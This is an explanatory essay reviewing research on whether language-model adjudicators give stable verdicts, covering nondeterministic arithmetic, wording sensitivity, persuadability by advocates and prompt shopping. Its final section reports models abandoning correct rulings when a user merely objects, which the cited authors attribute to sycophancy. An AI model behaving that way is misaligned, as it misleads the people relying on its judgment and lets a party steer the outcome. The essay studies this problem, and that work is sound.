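Testing for this problem is hard because the results can depend on the length of the text. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that a small model's scores did not vary with batch size when the text was 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the two leading scores at more than half of the steps. A housing authority that tested its system only on files of one length might get the same verdict every time, then get varying verdicts on shorter files.

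### What repeatable arithmetic costs

The Thinking Machines fix slows the server. In the company's test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement. Gond and colleagues point out that this slows every request in the batch. With eleven ordinary requests, their server produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed repeatable output, the rate fell to 415.

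The LLM-42 method produces text at full speed and checks it afterwards. The server recalculates a short stretch of recent tokens with the additions in a fixed order. It releases the tokens that match and, if it finds a mismatch, returns to the last matching token and continues from there. For more than half of the requests, the server never had to go back. Requests that don't need repeatable output can skip the check, so the amount of extra computation depends on how many requests use it.

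*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) prevents the variation instead of correcting it. The software gives a protected request a fixed-size slot in a fixed-size batch and pads any unused space, so the additions for that request follow the same order whoever else is using the server. Pairs of runs always produced the same text with BlockLock, compared with 52.59 per cent of the time with ordinary batching. The method increased running time by 0.5 to 0.8 per cent in PyTorch, a standard software library, and by 5.4 to 6.9 per cent in vLLM, a program for serving models to many users.

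The guarantee applies only to one fixed installation, because a different type of graphics processor may add numbers in a different order. That could matter to an auditor who wants to replay a decision years later. Qi and colleagues also tested only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and left models that use only some of their weights to future work. On one type of processor, a standard component gave varying results even when a request was processed alone, not in a batch. At the 280th step, one candidate token's score dropped from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another ahead of it and changed everything that followed.

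In November 2026, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty reported on training the model itself to be less vulnerable to rounding. Their method penalises small gaps between the two leading scores, so that rounding has fewer near-ties to reverse. On school mathematics problems, it reduced token reversals by 35 per cent compared with ordinary training. The share of answers that changed when a problem was run in a batch instead of alone fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent. But the share of correct answers also fell, from 35.9 to 33.1 per cent, and the benefit did not carry over to programming problems. They trained only very small models, with about half a billion weights at most.

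This approach can make reversals rarer but can't rule them out, because some near-ties remain and the rounding errors are as large as before. But the penalty pushes the model to favour its leading candidate more strongly whether or not that candidate is right, so a model trained this way on tenancy disputes might write more decisively about close cases without deciding them any better.

Anyone who runs their own server can therefore get repeatable output, and the overhead is falling. Customers of a commercial service have to rely on the provider for it, and in January 2026 Gond and colleagues described repeatable processing as largely confined to debugging and verification.

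### How often the verdict itself flips

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) compares language models to James Shull, a judge whom the Supreme Court of Virginia removed for deciding a child custody case with a coin toss. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 decisions by US federal appeals courts in which one of the three judges had dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the parties' names changed. They then gave each summary to language models 20 times at temperature zero and asked who should win.

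A case counted as unstable if even one of its 20 verdicts differed from the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6 per cent of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4 per cent. o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1, was tested on 50 of the cases and was unstable on 14.

These percentages are higher than the chance that a second run would change the verdict. If a model departs from its usual verdict 5 per cent of the time, at least one of 20 runs will differ about 64 per cent of the time. Many of the unstable cases for GPT-4o and Gemini were only just unstable. Still, anyone who received the unusual verdict would have lost a case that the same model, given the same papers, nearly always decided the other way.

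A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. The models had given different weight to the same arguments on different runs. In one case, they disagreed across runs about whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and they upheld the restriction only when they found that it did not.

These cases had divided real judges, so a defender of AI judges could fairly say that either result was respectable. But difficulty alone doesn't explain the instability. Most of the time, whether a case was unstable depended on which model was deciding it, and using a single judge was supposed to remove this kind of luck. Only 24 cases were unstable for all three of the main models, when about 12 would have been by coincidence alone.

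Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, studied a different kind of judging, in which a model chooses the better of two answers to a question. Developers use this method to rank other models. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the most common verdict on the same pair. At temperature zero, over ten runs per pair, the figure fell to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini.

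The averages do not show how much the pairs differed in stability, as the 52 per cent case and the 98 per cent case did. The flip rate averaged 2.9 per cent on 14 of the pairs and 23.6 per cent on the other 15. Across all the pairs, a vote of 11 runs was needed to match the majority of the full 50 with 95 per cent probability, but for the less stable pairs even 50 runs were not enough.

Two features of the design probably raised these rates. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of answers that were nearly equal in quality, and randomly changed their order between runs, so the inputs were not strictly identical. GPT-4o-mini tended to pick whichever answer came first, so the changes in order may have caused some of the flips. A courtroom system could avoid those flips by always presenting the parties in the same order, but it would then consistently favour one of them.

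*Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025) describes the largest test of repeated legal questions, with 12,000 runs. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 answered each task 1,000 times, under settings chosen to make the output as consistent as possible. Consistency was between 97 and 100 per cent on bar-exam-style multiple-choice questions. When the models had to apply legal principles to new facts, it was between 62 and 92 per cent on the simpler tasks and between 17 and 61 per cent on the complex ones. It was below 26 per cent on complex research tasks, which required the models to find and cite authorities.

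In these figures, two answers are consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome match. Two opinions that find for the tenant, one because of the children and the other because the landlord has no evidence, would count as inconsistent, even though the outcome is the same for the family. Verdicts must therefore have flipped less often than these scores suggest, perhaps much less.

The National Law Review article recommends breaking a long question into short ones. For the carpet, an operator might ask separately whether there is evidence of a spill, how many people lived in the flat and whether the mark lies where people walk. This would probably make the answers more repeatable. It would also make the system more like the scoring formula, since somebody would have to decide in advance which questions count and how to combine the answers.

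The models in these three studies are now old. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and the others from the first half of 2025. Their flip rates are weak evidence of how often a model released this autumn would change its verdict. Newer models tend to write out more reasoning, so rounding has more chances to change a token. But o1 also reasons at length, and it was more stable than GPT-4o despite its higher temperature.

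### Ten identical answers, all wrong

Newer models were far more consistent in a test reported in *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026). GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each received a table of results from a genetics experiment. The table gave a false discovery rate for every gene, and a low rate meant that the gene's activity probably did differ between the experiment's two conditions. The models had to select genes according to stated rules, and each did every task ten times. Their lists barely changed from run to run.

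Riasat compared these lists with the results of DESeq2, a standard statistical program. The score is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so 1 means identical lists and 0 means no genes in common.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select genes with a rate of 0.05 or less | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Select genes with a rate between 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
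| Choose the top 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On the last of these tasks, each of the three models returned the same list in all ten runs, so GPT-5.2 repeated a mostly wrong list ten times. In another task, Claude listed 20 genes per run that were not in the table. Scores of zero throughout are so odd for a task that partly involves filtering a column that the table may not have reached Claude properly. If so, the consistency of its ten answers did not reveal the fault.

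This was a single dataset, and the tasks had answers that a conventional program could calculate. Some parts of a deposit dispute can be calculated too. If a model always used eight years as the carpet's useful life when the parties had agreed on five, it would award £375 instead of £300 every time, and somebody would have to check the calculation to find the mistake. There is no reference answer for whether the patch is fair wear and tear, so a consistent error there would be even harder to find.

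### The objection to forcing a single answer

*Stochastic CHAOS* opposes making identical output the default, because a single run at temperature zero hides the model's uncertainty. A dispute that would split 52 to 48 under repeated sampling gets a single verdict, just like one that would split 98 to 2, and the parties can't tell how close it was.

The verdict at temperature zero may not be the more probable one. Suppose a model has three ways to begin its opinion. The first has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to a verdict for the landlord. The other two have a probability of 0.3 each and always lead to a verdict for the tenant. The tenant wins 60 per cent of the time under sampling, but the landlord wins every time at temperature zero because the software always picks the most likely opening.

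The paper recommends that operators aim for stable frequencies, so that repeated sampling gives the same mix of outcomes on any hardware, and for answers that keep the same meaning even if the wording varies. It also cites research in which models solved more mathematics problems when they sampled several lines of reasoning and took the most common answer. It warns that testers who look at only one fixed answer will underestimate the risk of rare but dangerous ones.

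This is a strong argument about testing, because anyone thinking of appointing a model to decide deposit disputes should want to know about the 2 per cent of verdicts that go the other way. It is weaker as an argument about deciding a case, because the deposit has to go somewhere and the losing party will want to know that the result did not depend on when the model was run.

An operator could meet much of the objection and still keep its verdicts repeatable. It could run each dispute 101 times with recorded seeds and repeatable arithmetic, and publish the split. If fewer than, say, 80 per cent of the verdicts agreed, it could send the case to a human adjudicator, using a threshold set in advance. Anyone with the same installation could reproduce all 101 verdicts. The family would learn if their case had split 52 to 49. A unanimous result could still be wrong, as GPT-5.2's ten identical gene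 lists were.

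## Whether rewording the question changes the verdict

Even if a server gives perfectly repeatable output, its operator still has to decide how to phrase the question. The instructions for the carpet dispute might ask "Does the tenant owe the landlord for the carpet?" or "Should the tenant pay the landlord for the carpet?" A human adjudicator would hardly notice the difference. Researchers test whether a model's verdict depends on the phrasing by keeping the case file identical and changing only the operator's wording.

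### Separating wording from chance

If a model decides for the tenant under one wording and for the landlord under another, the wording may be responsible, or the model might have changed its verdict even if it had received the first question again. Researchers can estimate the effect of wording by also repeating the identical question, then subtracting the rate at which verdicts change on repetition from the rate at which they change with rewording.

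Suppose a model decides 100 deposit disputes, then decides them again with identical prompts, and 95 of the verdicts match. When the operator rewords the question, only 88 match the original verdicts. Repetition alone accounts for 5 of the 12 mismatches, which leaves 7 percentage points due to wording. The distinction matters to the operator because making the model's arithmetic repeatable can remove the 5 points due to repetition but not the 7 due to wording.

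Making the output repeatable can increase the effect of wording. If the tenant's chance of winning is p under one wording and q under the other, two runs with the same wording agree, on average, with probability ½[p² + (1 − p)² + q² + (1 − q)²]. Two runs with different wordings agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The difference is (p − q)². With the 60 and 45 per cent chances of the earlier carpet example, that is only about 2 percentage points, because even runs with the same wording agree only about half the time. At temperature zero those chances become 100 per cent and zero, so the difference rises to 100 points.

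Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, found a milder version of this in real models. They had Qwen3.6-27B choose the better of two answers under 48 wordings of the instructions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the disagreement between identical runs from about 35 per cent to less than 1 per cent, but raised the disagreement due to wording from 1.1 to 5.4 points. Verdicts under different wordings still matched more often, 71 per cent of the time instead of 57. Nearly all the remaining variation came from the wording and layout of the prompt, so an operator cannot detect it by only rerunning the same prompt.

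### Twenty-five models under two wordings

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) applied the subtraction to 25 models and 880 items. Each item came with two instructions that differed only in wording, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" All but one model ran at temperature zero. The table gives the agreement lost to rewording, in percentage points, on average and for the most and least stable of the 16 models with usable results on every task.

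| Task | Average | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 | 6.2 | 33.0 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 | 1.6 | 10.2 |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 | 1.2 | 7.0 |

The averages leave out any result where a model agreed with itself less than 90 per cent of the time, since a low gap means little when a model is that inconsistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss of less than 2 points as too small to matter. They also did not count models from the same developer as independent evidence, because such models tend to share training data and behave alike. After that adjustment, they could establish a loss above 2 points only for coherence and truth.

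Most of the large effect on coherence came from the five-point scale. When the researchers counted ratings of 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the average loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Like a rating, a deposit award can take more than two values, since an adjudicator can award any sum from nothing to £500. Wording will therefore probably matter more often when an operator asks how much the tenant owes than when the operator asks whether the tenant owes anything. Part of the difference arises because a yes-or-no verdict can hide a change in the underlying probability. At temperature zero, a rewording that lowers the tenant's chance of winning from 95 to 55 per cent leaves the verdict unchanged.

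Choosing a larger model did not reliably help. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights lost 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points on the truth task, and 3.2, 0.4 and 3.6 points on relevance. Models differed a great deal, as the table shows, but an operator would have to test them to find out which was stable. The study included no OpenAI models.

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and inside an agent harness, software that lets a model carry out tasks instead of just answering a prompt. The harness supplied items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. Run directly, Haiku repeated its coherence rating 99.8 per cent of the time under the same wording and 79.2 per cent under a new one. In the harness, those figures were 68.4 and 56.0 per cent. The gap between the same wording and a new one narrowed from 20.6 to 12.4 points, even though the ratings were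 less consistent in both cases. An operator who plans to run an adjudicator inside a harness should test it there, and should check how often it repeats its ratings under the same wording before looking at the gap.

The researchers withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one of its instructions asked whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant the response was accurate. The scoring ignored this reversal and counted a model as contradicting itself when it answered both questions correctly. The new version has no reversed questions, but nobody has independently checked that the two instructions in each of its 40 pairs ask for the same judgment.

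Deciding a lawsuit is a different task from rating summaries. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested models on European human-rights cases, rewording the question without changing the facts or the cited authority. Between 13.8 and 23.3 per cent of the verdicts changed, depending on the model. Each model judged only thirty cases, so the higher figure amounts to seven cases, and some of those verdicts might have changed on a second run even without rewording.

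Yagubyan ran a small test of two OpenAI models, comparing the majority verdicts from 20 runs under each of two equivalent instructions. The majority changed in 5 of 20 cases. Because each majority came from 20 runs, repetition is a less likely explanation for these changes. The models were judging deliberately close comparisons, so this rate is nearer to a worst case than to an average one.

### Asking the question the other way round

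Some American judges have consulted language models on what words ordinarily mean. In a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered an in-ground trampoline, federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked models what the word ordinarily meant. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give stable answers to such questions. They put 138 insurance scenarios to 15 models, asking in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss.

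In one version the model had to say whether it agreed that the policyholder was covered, and in another whether it agreed that the policyholder was *not* covered. Switching between them changed the share of "covered" verdicts by 44 percentage points for Llama-70B and by 46 for the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. That version overwhelmingly agreed with the "not covered" statement, whatever the scenario.

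Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict under all nine versions of the question. Some versions would confuse a person, such as one asking whether the model *disagrees* that the policyholder is *not* covered. But even after the researchers set aside the four most troublesome versions, the remaining five produced the same verdict in only a third of the combinations. GPT-4 was more consistent than most models, with at least eight of its nine answers matching on about half of the scenarios.

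These models are a poor guide to current ones. The researchers chose models with little or no training beyond predicting text and following instructions, because some lawyers had argued that exposure to enormous amounts of ordinary English qualified a model to interpret it. The experiment is good evidence against that argument.

*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) included somewhat newer models and used simpler reversals, such as "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?" A consistent model answers yes to one and no to the other. In another example, a model assessed a reply to someone who wanted a phishing email. It answered yes when asked whether the reply gave usable guidance, and yes again when asked whether the reply avoided giving any.

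Averaged over four tasks, GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers on 5.7 per cent of items, GPT-5 on 5.8 per cent, GPT-4o on 7.6 per cent, Llama 3.3 70B on 7.9 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B on 23.7 per cent. Llama 3.2 1B did so on 66.3 per cent, a higher rate than tossing coins would produce. These figures include any disagreement that would have appeared if the same wording had been run again, so the effect of rewording may be smaller.

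Size mattered more here than in JudgeSense. In the Qwen 2.5 family, contradictions fell from 59.5 per cent with 3 billion weights to 7.0 per cent with 72 billion, though not steadily. The results differ possibly because very small models often mishandle the word "not", whereas the comparison in JudgeSense started at 8 billion weights and used no negation.

When the models contradicted themselves, OpenAI's were slightly too ready to answer no, and the Llama models slightly too ready to answer yes. For most models the lean was under 3 percentage points, but one small Qwen model leaned towards no by 18. An operator could ask either "Is the carpet patch fair wear and tear?" or "Is the carpet patch damage?" If the model leans towards no, the first question favours the landlord and the second favours the tenant. In any one dispute this might look like noise, but when every case gets the same question,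 whoever drafts it determines whether the verdicts are biased towards landlords or tenants.

Some rewordings, however, change the legal question, so a different answer can be correct. Of the questions "Is the patch damage?" and "Has the landlord shown that the patch is damage?", only the second puts the burden of proof on the landlord. With no evidence either way, a good adjudicator could find the first unanswerable but would answer no to the second. A model used in a legal system should respond to that difference, so lawyers need to check that the paired questions in a test of wording consistency are equivalent.

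### Prompt shopping

Purushothama and colleagues worry about "prompt shopping", in which someone with an interest in the outcome keeps rewording the question until the model gives the answer they want. In their experiment, someone who could try all nine versions of the question would have been able to get whichever verdict they wanted in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations. Even with GPT-4, this would have worked in 133 of the 138 scenarios.

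A judge who consults a chatbot in private could, without noticing, keep rewording a question until the answer seemed right. The opinion would then quote only one exchange. A tenant or landlord could not reword the question in a system where the operator writes it. A scheme like Hall's, which publishes the prompt before the dispute arises, also prevents anyone from rewording it afterwards.

Whoever writes the prompt beforehand can still choose a wording that favours one side. Suppose a landlords' association runs a deposit scheme and tests fifty wordings on a thousand old disputes. Landlords win between 46 and 54 per cent of the time, depending on the wording, and the association adopts the one that gives 54. Publishing the prompt would not reveal how it was chosen, because the question would look neutral and the 49 rejected wordings would remain unpublished. A rule requiring an independent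 body to draw the wording by lot from an agreed list would prevent this kind of selection.

### The reply that rigid scoring is to blame

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to wording in published tests comes from how researchers score the answers. A grading program may search for the letter B and mark a model wrong for writing out the second option in full. Another common method compares the probabilities of the four answer letters without checking what the model would have written. If a new wording changes only the form of the model's answer, either method can wrongly record a different answer.

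Across seven models and six tests, most of the apparent effect of rewording on overall scores disappeared when a second language model graded the answers by their meaning. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across 12 wordings under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Grading by meaning reduced the standard deviation to half a point. Human graders largely agreed with the second model. A well-designed conventional grader for mathematics worked about as well.

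This reply is strong for comparing models by their scores but much weaker for a binding verdict, because an overall score can stay the same while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of the six tests under all 12 wordings. The answers were all right or all wrong on 73 per cent of the questions overall, but on only 52 per cent for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. On the rest, rewording changed whether the answer was right. These changes mostly cancel out in an average, but a tenant who wrongly loses £300 is not compensated when another tenant wrongly keeps £300.

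Any two wordings would disagree less than 27 per cent of the time, since a single exception among the 12 is enough to count. But people judged these answers by their meaning, so rigid scoring cannot explain the changes. It also doesn't easily explain the results from JudgeSense, where models chose from a small fixed set of answers. Anyone who replaces a rigid grader with a language model assumes that the model's verdicts don't depend on how its instructions are worded, and anyone who uses a language model as an adjudicator makes the same assumption.

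Rigid scoring could still cause injustice in a deployed system. If the software that reads the model's decision records "the landlord's claim fails" as a win for the landlord, the family loses its money even though the model decided in its favour. This kind of error is comparatively easy to fix, and an operator should check for it before blaming the model.

### The reply that people do it too

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend on how a question is asked. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested people and five openly available models with the same changes to the instructions. The tasks were to rate how offensive a comment was and to identify the emotion in a text. Each person saw only one version of each task.

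Both people and models answered differently when given a different set of labels. Spelling mistakes and reversed label order affected models more than people. A reminder to be careful changed people's emotion labels but barely affected the models'.

By the study's main measure, people's answers moved 0.32 from the baseline on average, compared with 0.22 for the models'. But the human figure was nearly the same for every change, even trivial ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to sample size, since each version of an item had only ten human answers but a hundred from each model. Subtraction is meant to solve this problem, because small groups of people would have differed somewhat even under identical instructions.

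Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared people and models more directly. They wrote five versions of the instructions for each of several judging tasks and gave them to ten experienced annotators and five models. Their measure of agreement is 1 when all the answers match and 0 when they match no more often than chance. The annotators scored 0.80 across different versions. The models scored 0.89 when the instructions stayed the same. When the instructions varied, the models averaged 0.40 in the paper's breakdown by model, and the paper also gives a figure of 0.24, both far below the annotators' score.

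An older study, described in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), had more favorable results. It asked models 8,000 questions on 300 topics, including many paraphrases. The largest models were fairly consistent, sometimes more so than the human participants, but they became less consistent as topics grew more controversial, doing much better on Thanksgiving than on euthanasia. People take cases to an adjudicator because they disagree about them, so results on uncontroversial topics are weaker evidence of how a model would perform in that role.

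The reply shows that perfect wording consistency is the wrong standard, because no human institution meets it. But the people in these studies were annotators labelling comments and chatbot answers, and nobody has shown that a trained adjudicator applying a statute would be swayed as much. Accepting the reply also means giving up the promise by advocates of AI judges that like cases would be treated alike, because that requires a model to be steadier than people.

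### One wording for every case

The obvious remedy is for the operator to use one wording in every dispute. This makes treatment more equal, because no tenant then does worse than another over how their question was phrased. It also hides the 7 points in the worked example.

However, those 7 points still represent about seven tenants or landlords in every hundred who get their result because the operator chose one phrase over another with the same meaning. If the scheme had adopted the other phrase from the start, they would have received the opposite verdict, also with perfect consistency.

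The operator can't solve this by looking for the best wording, either. Subasic and colleagues found that no version of the instructions was consistently best across their datasets. On the three datasets with published human ratings, the best version and the original matched those ratings almost equally well. Their correlations differed by at most 0.02, so accuracy gives the operator little reason to prefer either.

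Nobody can tell from the phrases "factually correct" and "accurate" which families will lose their deposits under each, so nobody can argue about the choice between them on its merits. A defender could answer that the law is full of arbitrary choices. A scheme has to pick a number of years that a carpet should last, for example, and could pick five or six. But anyone can work out that the tenant owes £300 if the number is five and would owe more if it were six, so a tenants' group can object before the scheme adopts it.

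### Voting across wordings

An operator could commit to five wordings instead of one and take the majority verdict. For yes-or-no questions, Subasic and colleagues found that the original wording gave the same answer as the majority of the five wordings 94.7 per cent of the time, so voting would change about one verdict in nineteen. On questions with more possible answers, no answer won a majority in 41 per cent of cases. This again suggests that a model will be less dependable on how much a tenant owes than on whether the tenant owes anything.

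Accepting only answers that more than half of the wordings supported also brought the models closer to human ratings. On one dataset, the correlation rose from 0.54 for a simple average to 0.63. Part of that improvement may come from leaving out the cases where the wordings disagreed. A deposit scheme can't leave those cases undecided, so it would have to send them to a person. The researchers didn't compare five wordings with five runs of a single wording, so they don't know how much of the benefit came from varying the words.

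Taking a majority vote across wordings, like voting across repeated runs, does little to stabilise the verdict in the closest cases. If 52 per cent of all reasonable wordings favour the tenant, a random set of five will produce a majority for the tenant about 54 per cent of the time, so the verdict depends on which five wordings the operator picked.

Taking a vote across several wordings can't remove a bias that all the wordings share. Feng and colleagues took votes from four runs, using two wordings and showing the two candidate answers in both orders. At temperature zero, 39 per cent of Qwen's votes split two against two. In nearly all of the ties they examined, the model had picked whichever answer came first, under both wordings. This preference led to ties because the researchers had reversed the order in half of the runs. If they had varied only the wording, the vote would have been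 unanimous.

An operator could use the same method to offset a model's tendency to answer yes or no, by asking equally often whether the patch is fair wear and tear and whether it goes beyond fair wear and tear. If the model answers no to both, it has no stable verdict. The scheme could set a rule in advance that a split vote goes to a human adjudicator, or that the landlord's claim fails because the landlord has not proved it. Landlords and tenants could argue for or against either rule, but not over which of two synonyms the question uses.

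## Whether the way a case is presented changes the verdict

The operator's question takes up only a few lines of the prompt. The tenant and the landlord write most of the rest, and one of them usually writes better than the other.

It was a fault when a synonym in the operator's question changed a verdict, but an adjudicator is supposed to respond to arguments. If the tenant points out that the patch lies exactly where people step through the door, and the adjudicator had missed this, the verdict should be able to change. But the adjudicator is rewarding good writing if the tenant would have lost by making the same point in a clumsier letter.

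Suttle and Lillis (2026) argue in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a judge who never changes their mind in response to a good argument is a bad judge, and so is one who always sides with the most convincing advocate. They set out to measure where language models fall between the two.

### Four advocates and twenty judges

Suttle and Lillis, like Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, used appeals on which the judges had disagreed. They chose 15, five each from the US federal appeals courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. Four language models, acting as advocates, wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side of each case. GPT-5.1 was the most persuasive and GPT-4o the least, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in between.

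Twenty judge set-ups then decided the cases. Most came in pairs that used the same model with different amounts of reasoning. In each trial, the judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, each written by a different advocate. The experiment assigned advocates to sides at random, so the merits of the cases should cancel out over many trials. If the arguments made no difference, every advocate would win about half the time.

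The measure of *persuadability* is the distance from that half. If two advocates meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ of the trials, it is

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If an advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the judge's score is 0.25. Twice the score, 2p, is the average change in a party's chance of winning when the two sides exchange advocates. At a score of 0.25, a tenant with an evenly balanced case would win 75 per cent of the time with the better advocate and 25 per cent with the worse one.

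Every judge could be persuaded. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won 58 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 63 to 90 per cent of the time. When the judge was one of the largest commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1), that range was 66 to 79 per cent, so swapping advocates would change a party's chance of winning by 31 to 59 percentage points. Each win rate comes from only about a hundred trials, so small differences between judges mean little.

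These were hard cases, and a good argument should matter most when the law leaves the answer open. If the landlord has no inventory or photographs, the outcome would presumably depend much less on the quality of the tenant's letter.

Suttle and Lillis acknowledge a more serious limit, the lack of a human baseline. Nobody has given senior lawyers or judges the same arguments and counted how often the better advocate won. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the 72 per cent for GPT-5.1 is better or worse than what litigants already get. People who pay for expensive barristers evidently expect their choice of barrister to make some difference. Suttle and Lillis regard how much difference is too much as a political question about how a justice system should treat people who argue badly.

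### Firm or merely confused

A low score can come from a judge that forms its own view and keeps to it, or from one that can't tell a good argument from a bad one, since neither advocate would then have an advantage. To distinguish between these explanations, Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. In the other, they had each judge decide a case without arguments, then gave it a fresh prompt containing only an argument for the side it had ruled against. The table gives the results for six of the set-ups, in per cent.

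| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, most unequal pairing | Verdict changes when the order is reversed | Verdict changes after an argument for the other side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67 | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 18 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 90 | 16 | 76 |
| Magistral Small | 72 | 38 | 86 |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63 | 58 | 82 |

(Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro before the later tests, so the second and third columns are for Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

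GPT-5 nano changed its verdict 58 per cent of the time when the order was reversed, more often than if each verdict had been decided by a coin toss, and it gave way to a one-sided argument in 82 per cent of cases. The first column alone makes it look like the most independent judge in the table. Magistral Small matches GPT-5.1 in that column but differs greatly from it in the other two. An operator who chose a judge for its low persuadability could easily end up with one that wasn't following the arguments.

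Some of the reversals are due to chance. Without any arguments, Gemini gave its usual verdict on a case 92 per cent of the time. At that rate, two identical runs would disagree on between 8 and 15 per cent of cases, depending on how the unusual verdicts are spread across cases, so the order of the parties may have had no effect on Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97 per cent of the time, so chance would account for disagreement on only 3 to 6 per cent of cases. Most of its 18 per cent reversal rate must have another cause, and the order of the parties is the obvious one.

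### What the better advocate was better at

An advocate can win by raising a point the judge would have missed, which improves the decision, or by making the same point more fluently, which may not. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate these two effects by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments the real lawyers had used. If advocates persuade through content, the summary should narrow the gap between strong and weak ones. Persuadability fell in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but never by a statistically significant amount.

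A more direct test matched two copies of the same advocate against each other, only one of which had the summary. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, usually by a small margin. GPT-4o gained more from the summary than GPT-5.1, as one would expect if GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, had been missing points of law.

Persuadability was also mostly higher in the American cases than in the Irish ones. Suttle and Lillis take this as a hint that the substance of an argument matters, since models have probably learned more American law and should therefore be better at recognising a good American argument. But with only five cases from each country, the difference could easily be due to the particular cases used.

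Two law graduates also picked which argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, barely more than chance. Both ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the judge models did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, though the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive. The judge models may therefore be responding to something that lawyers don't value, but the comparison is weak evidence because it relies on only two graduates, who agreed so little.

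A deposit scheme could offer both sides the same model to draft their submissions. This could reduce the problem without solving the puzzle. A tenant who forgot to photograph the carpet would still lack that evidence, but the landlord's letter would no longer be better merely because a letting agent wrote it.

### When the losing party objects

Suttle and Lillis tested whether AI judges would change their verdicts when a user disagreed. They showed each judge its own earlier ruling, followed by an argument for the losing side as the user's reply. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict 11 per cent of the time, less often than when it saw the argument without its ruling, as if the ruling had anchored it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 55 per cent of the time, up from 11 per cent without the ruling. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, running without extended reasoning, the rate rose from 29 to 88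 per cent. The arguments were no better than before, and Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude results to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained to be helpful to agree with the user.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found the same tendency on multiple-choice questions, which have right answers. Eight models each answered a question and then saw a conflicting answer taken from another model. When the conflicting answer came as a user's reply with full reasoning, the models adopted it 56 per cent of the time. When they saw both answers side by side and had to pick the better one, they chose the conflicting answer 44 per cent of the time.

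The most effective challenge simply stated what the answer should be, with no reasoning. It succeeded 84.5 per cent of the time, and 76 per cent of the time when the model had been right to begin with. A more formal request that asked the model to weigh the same bare answer against its earlier analysis succeeded only 24 per cent of the time. One explanation is that a blunt correction resembles an order, and chatbots learn to follow their users' orders. That is reasonable in an assistant, but a user who objects to a deposit award is one of the parties to the dispute.

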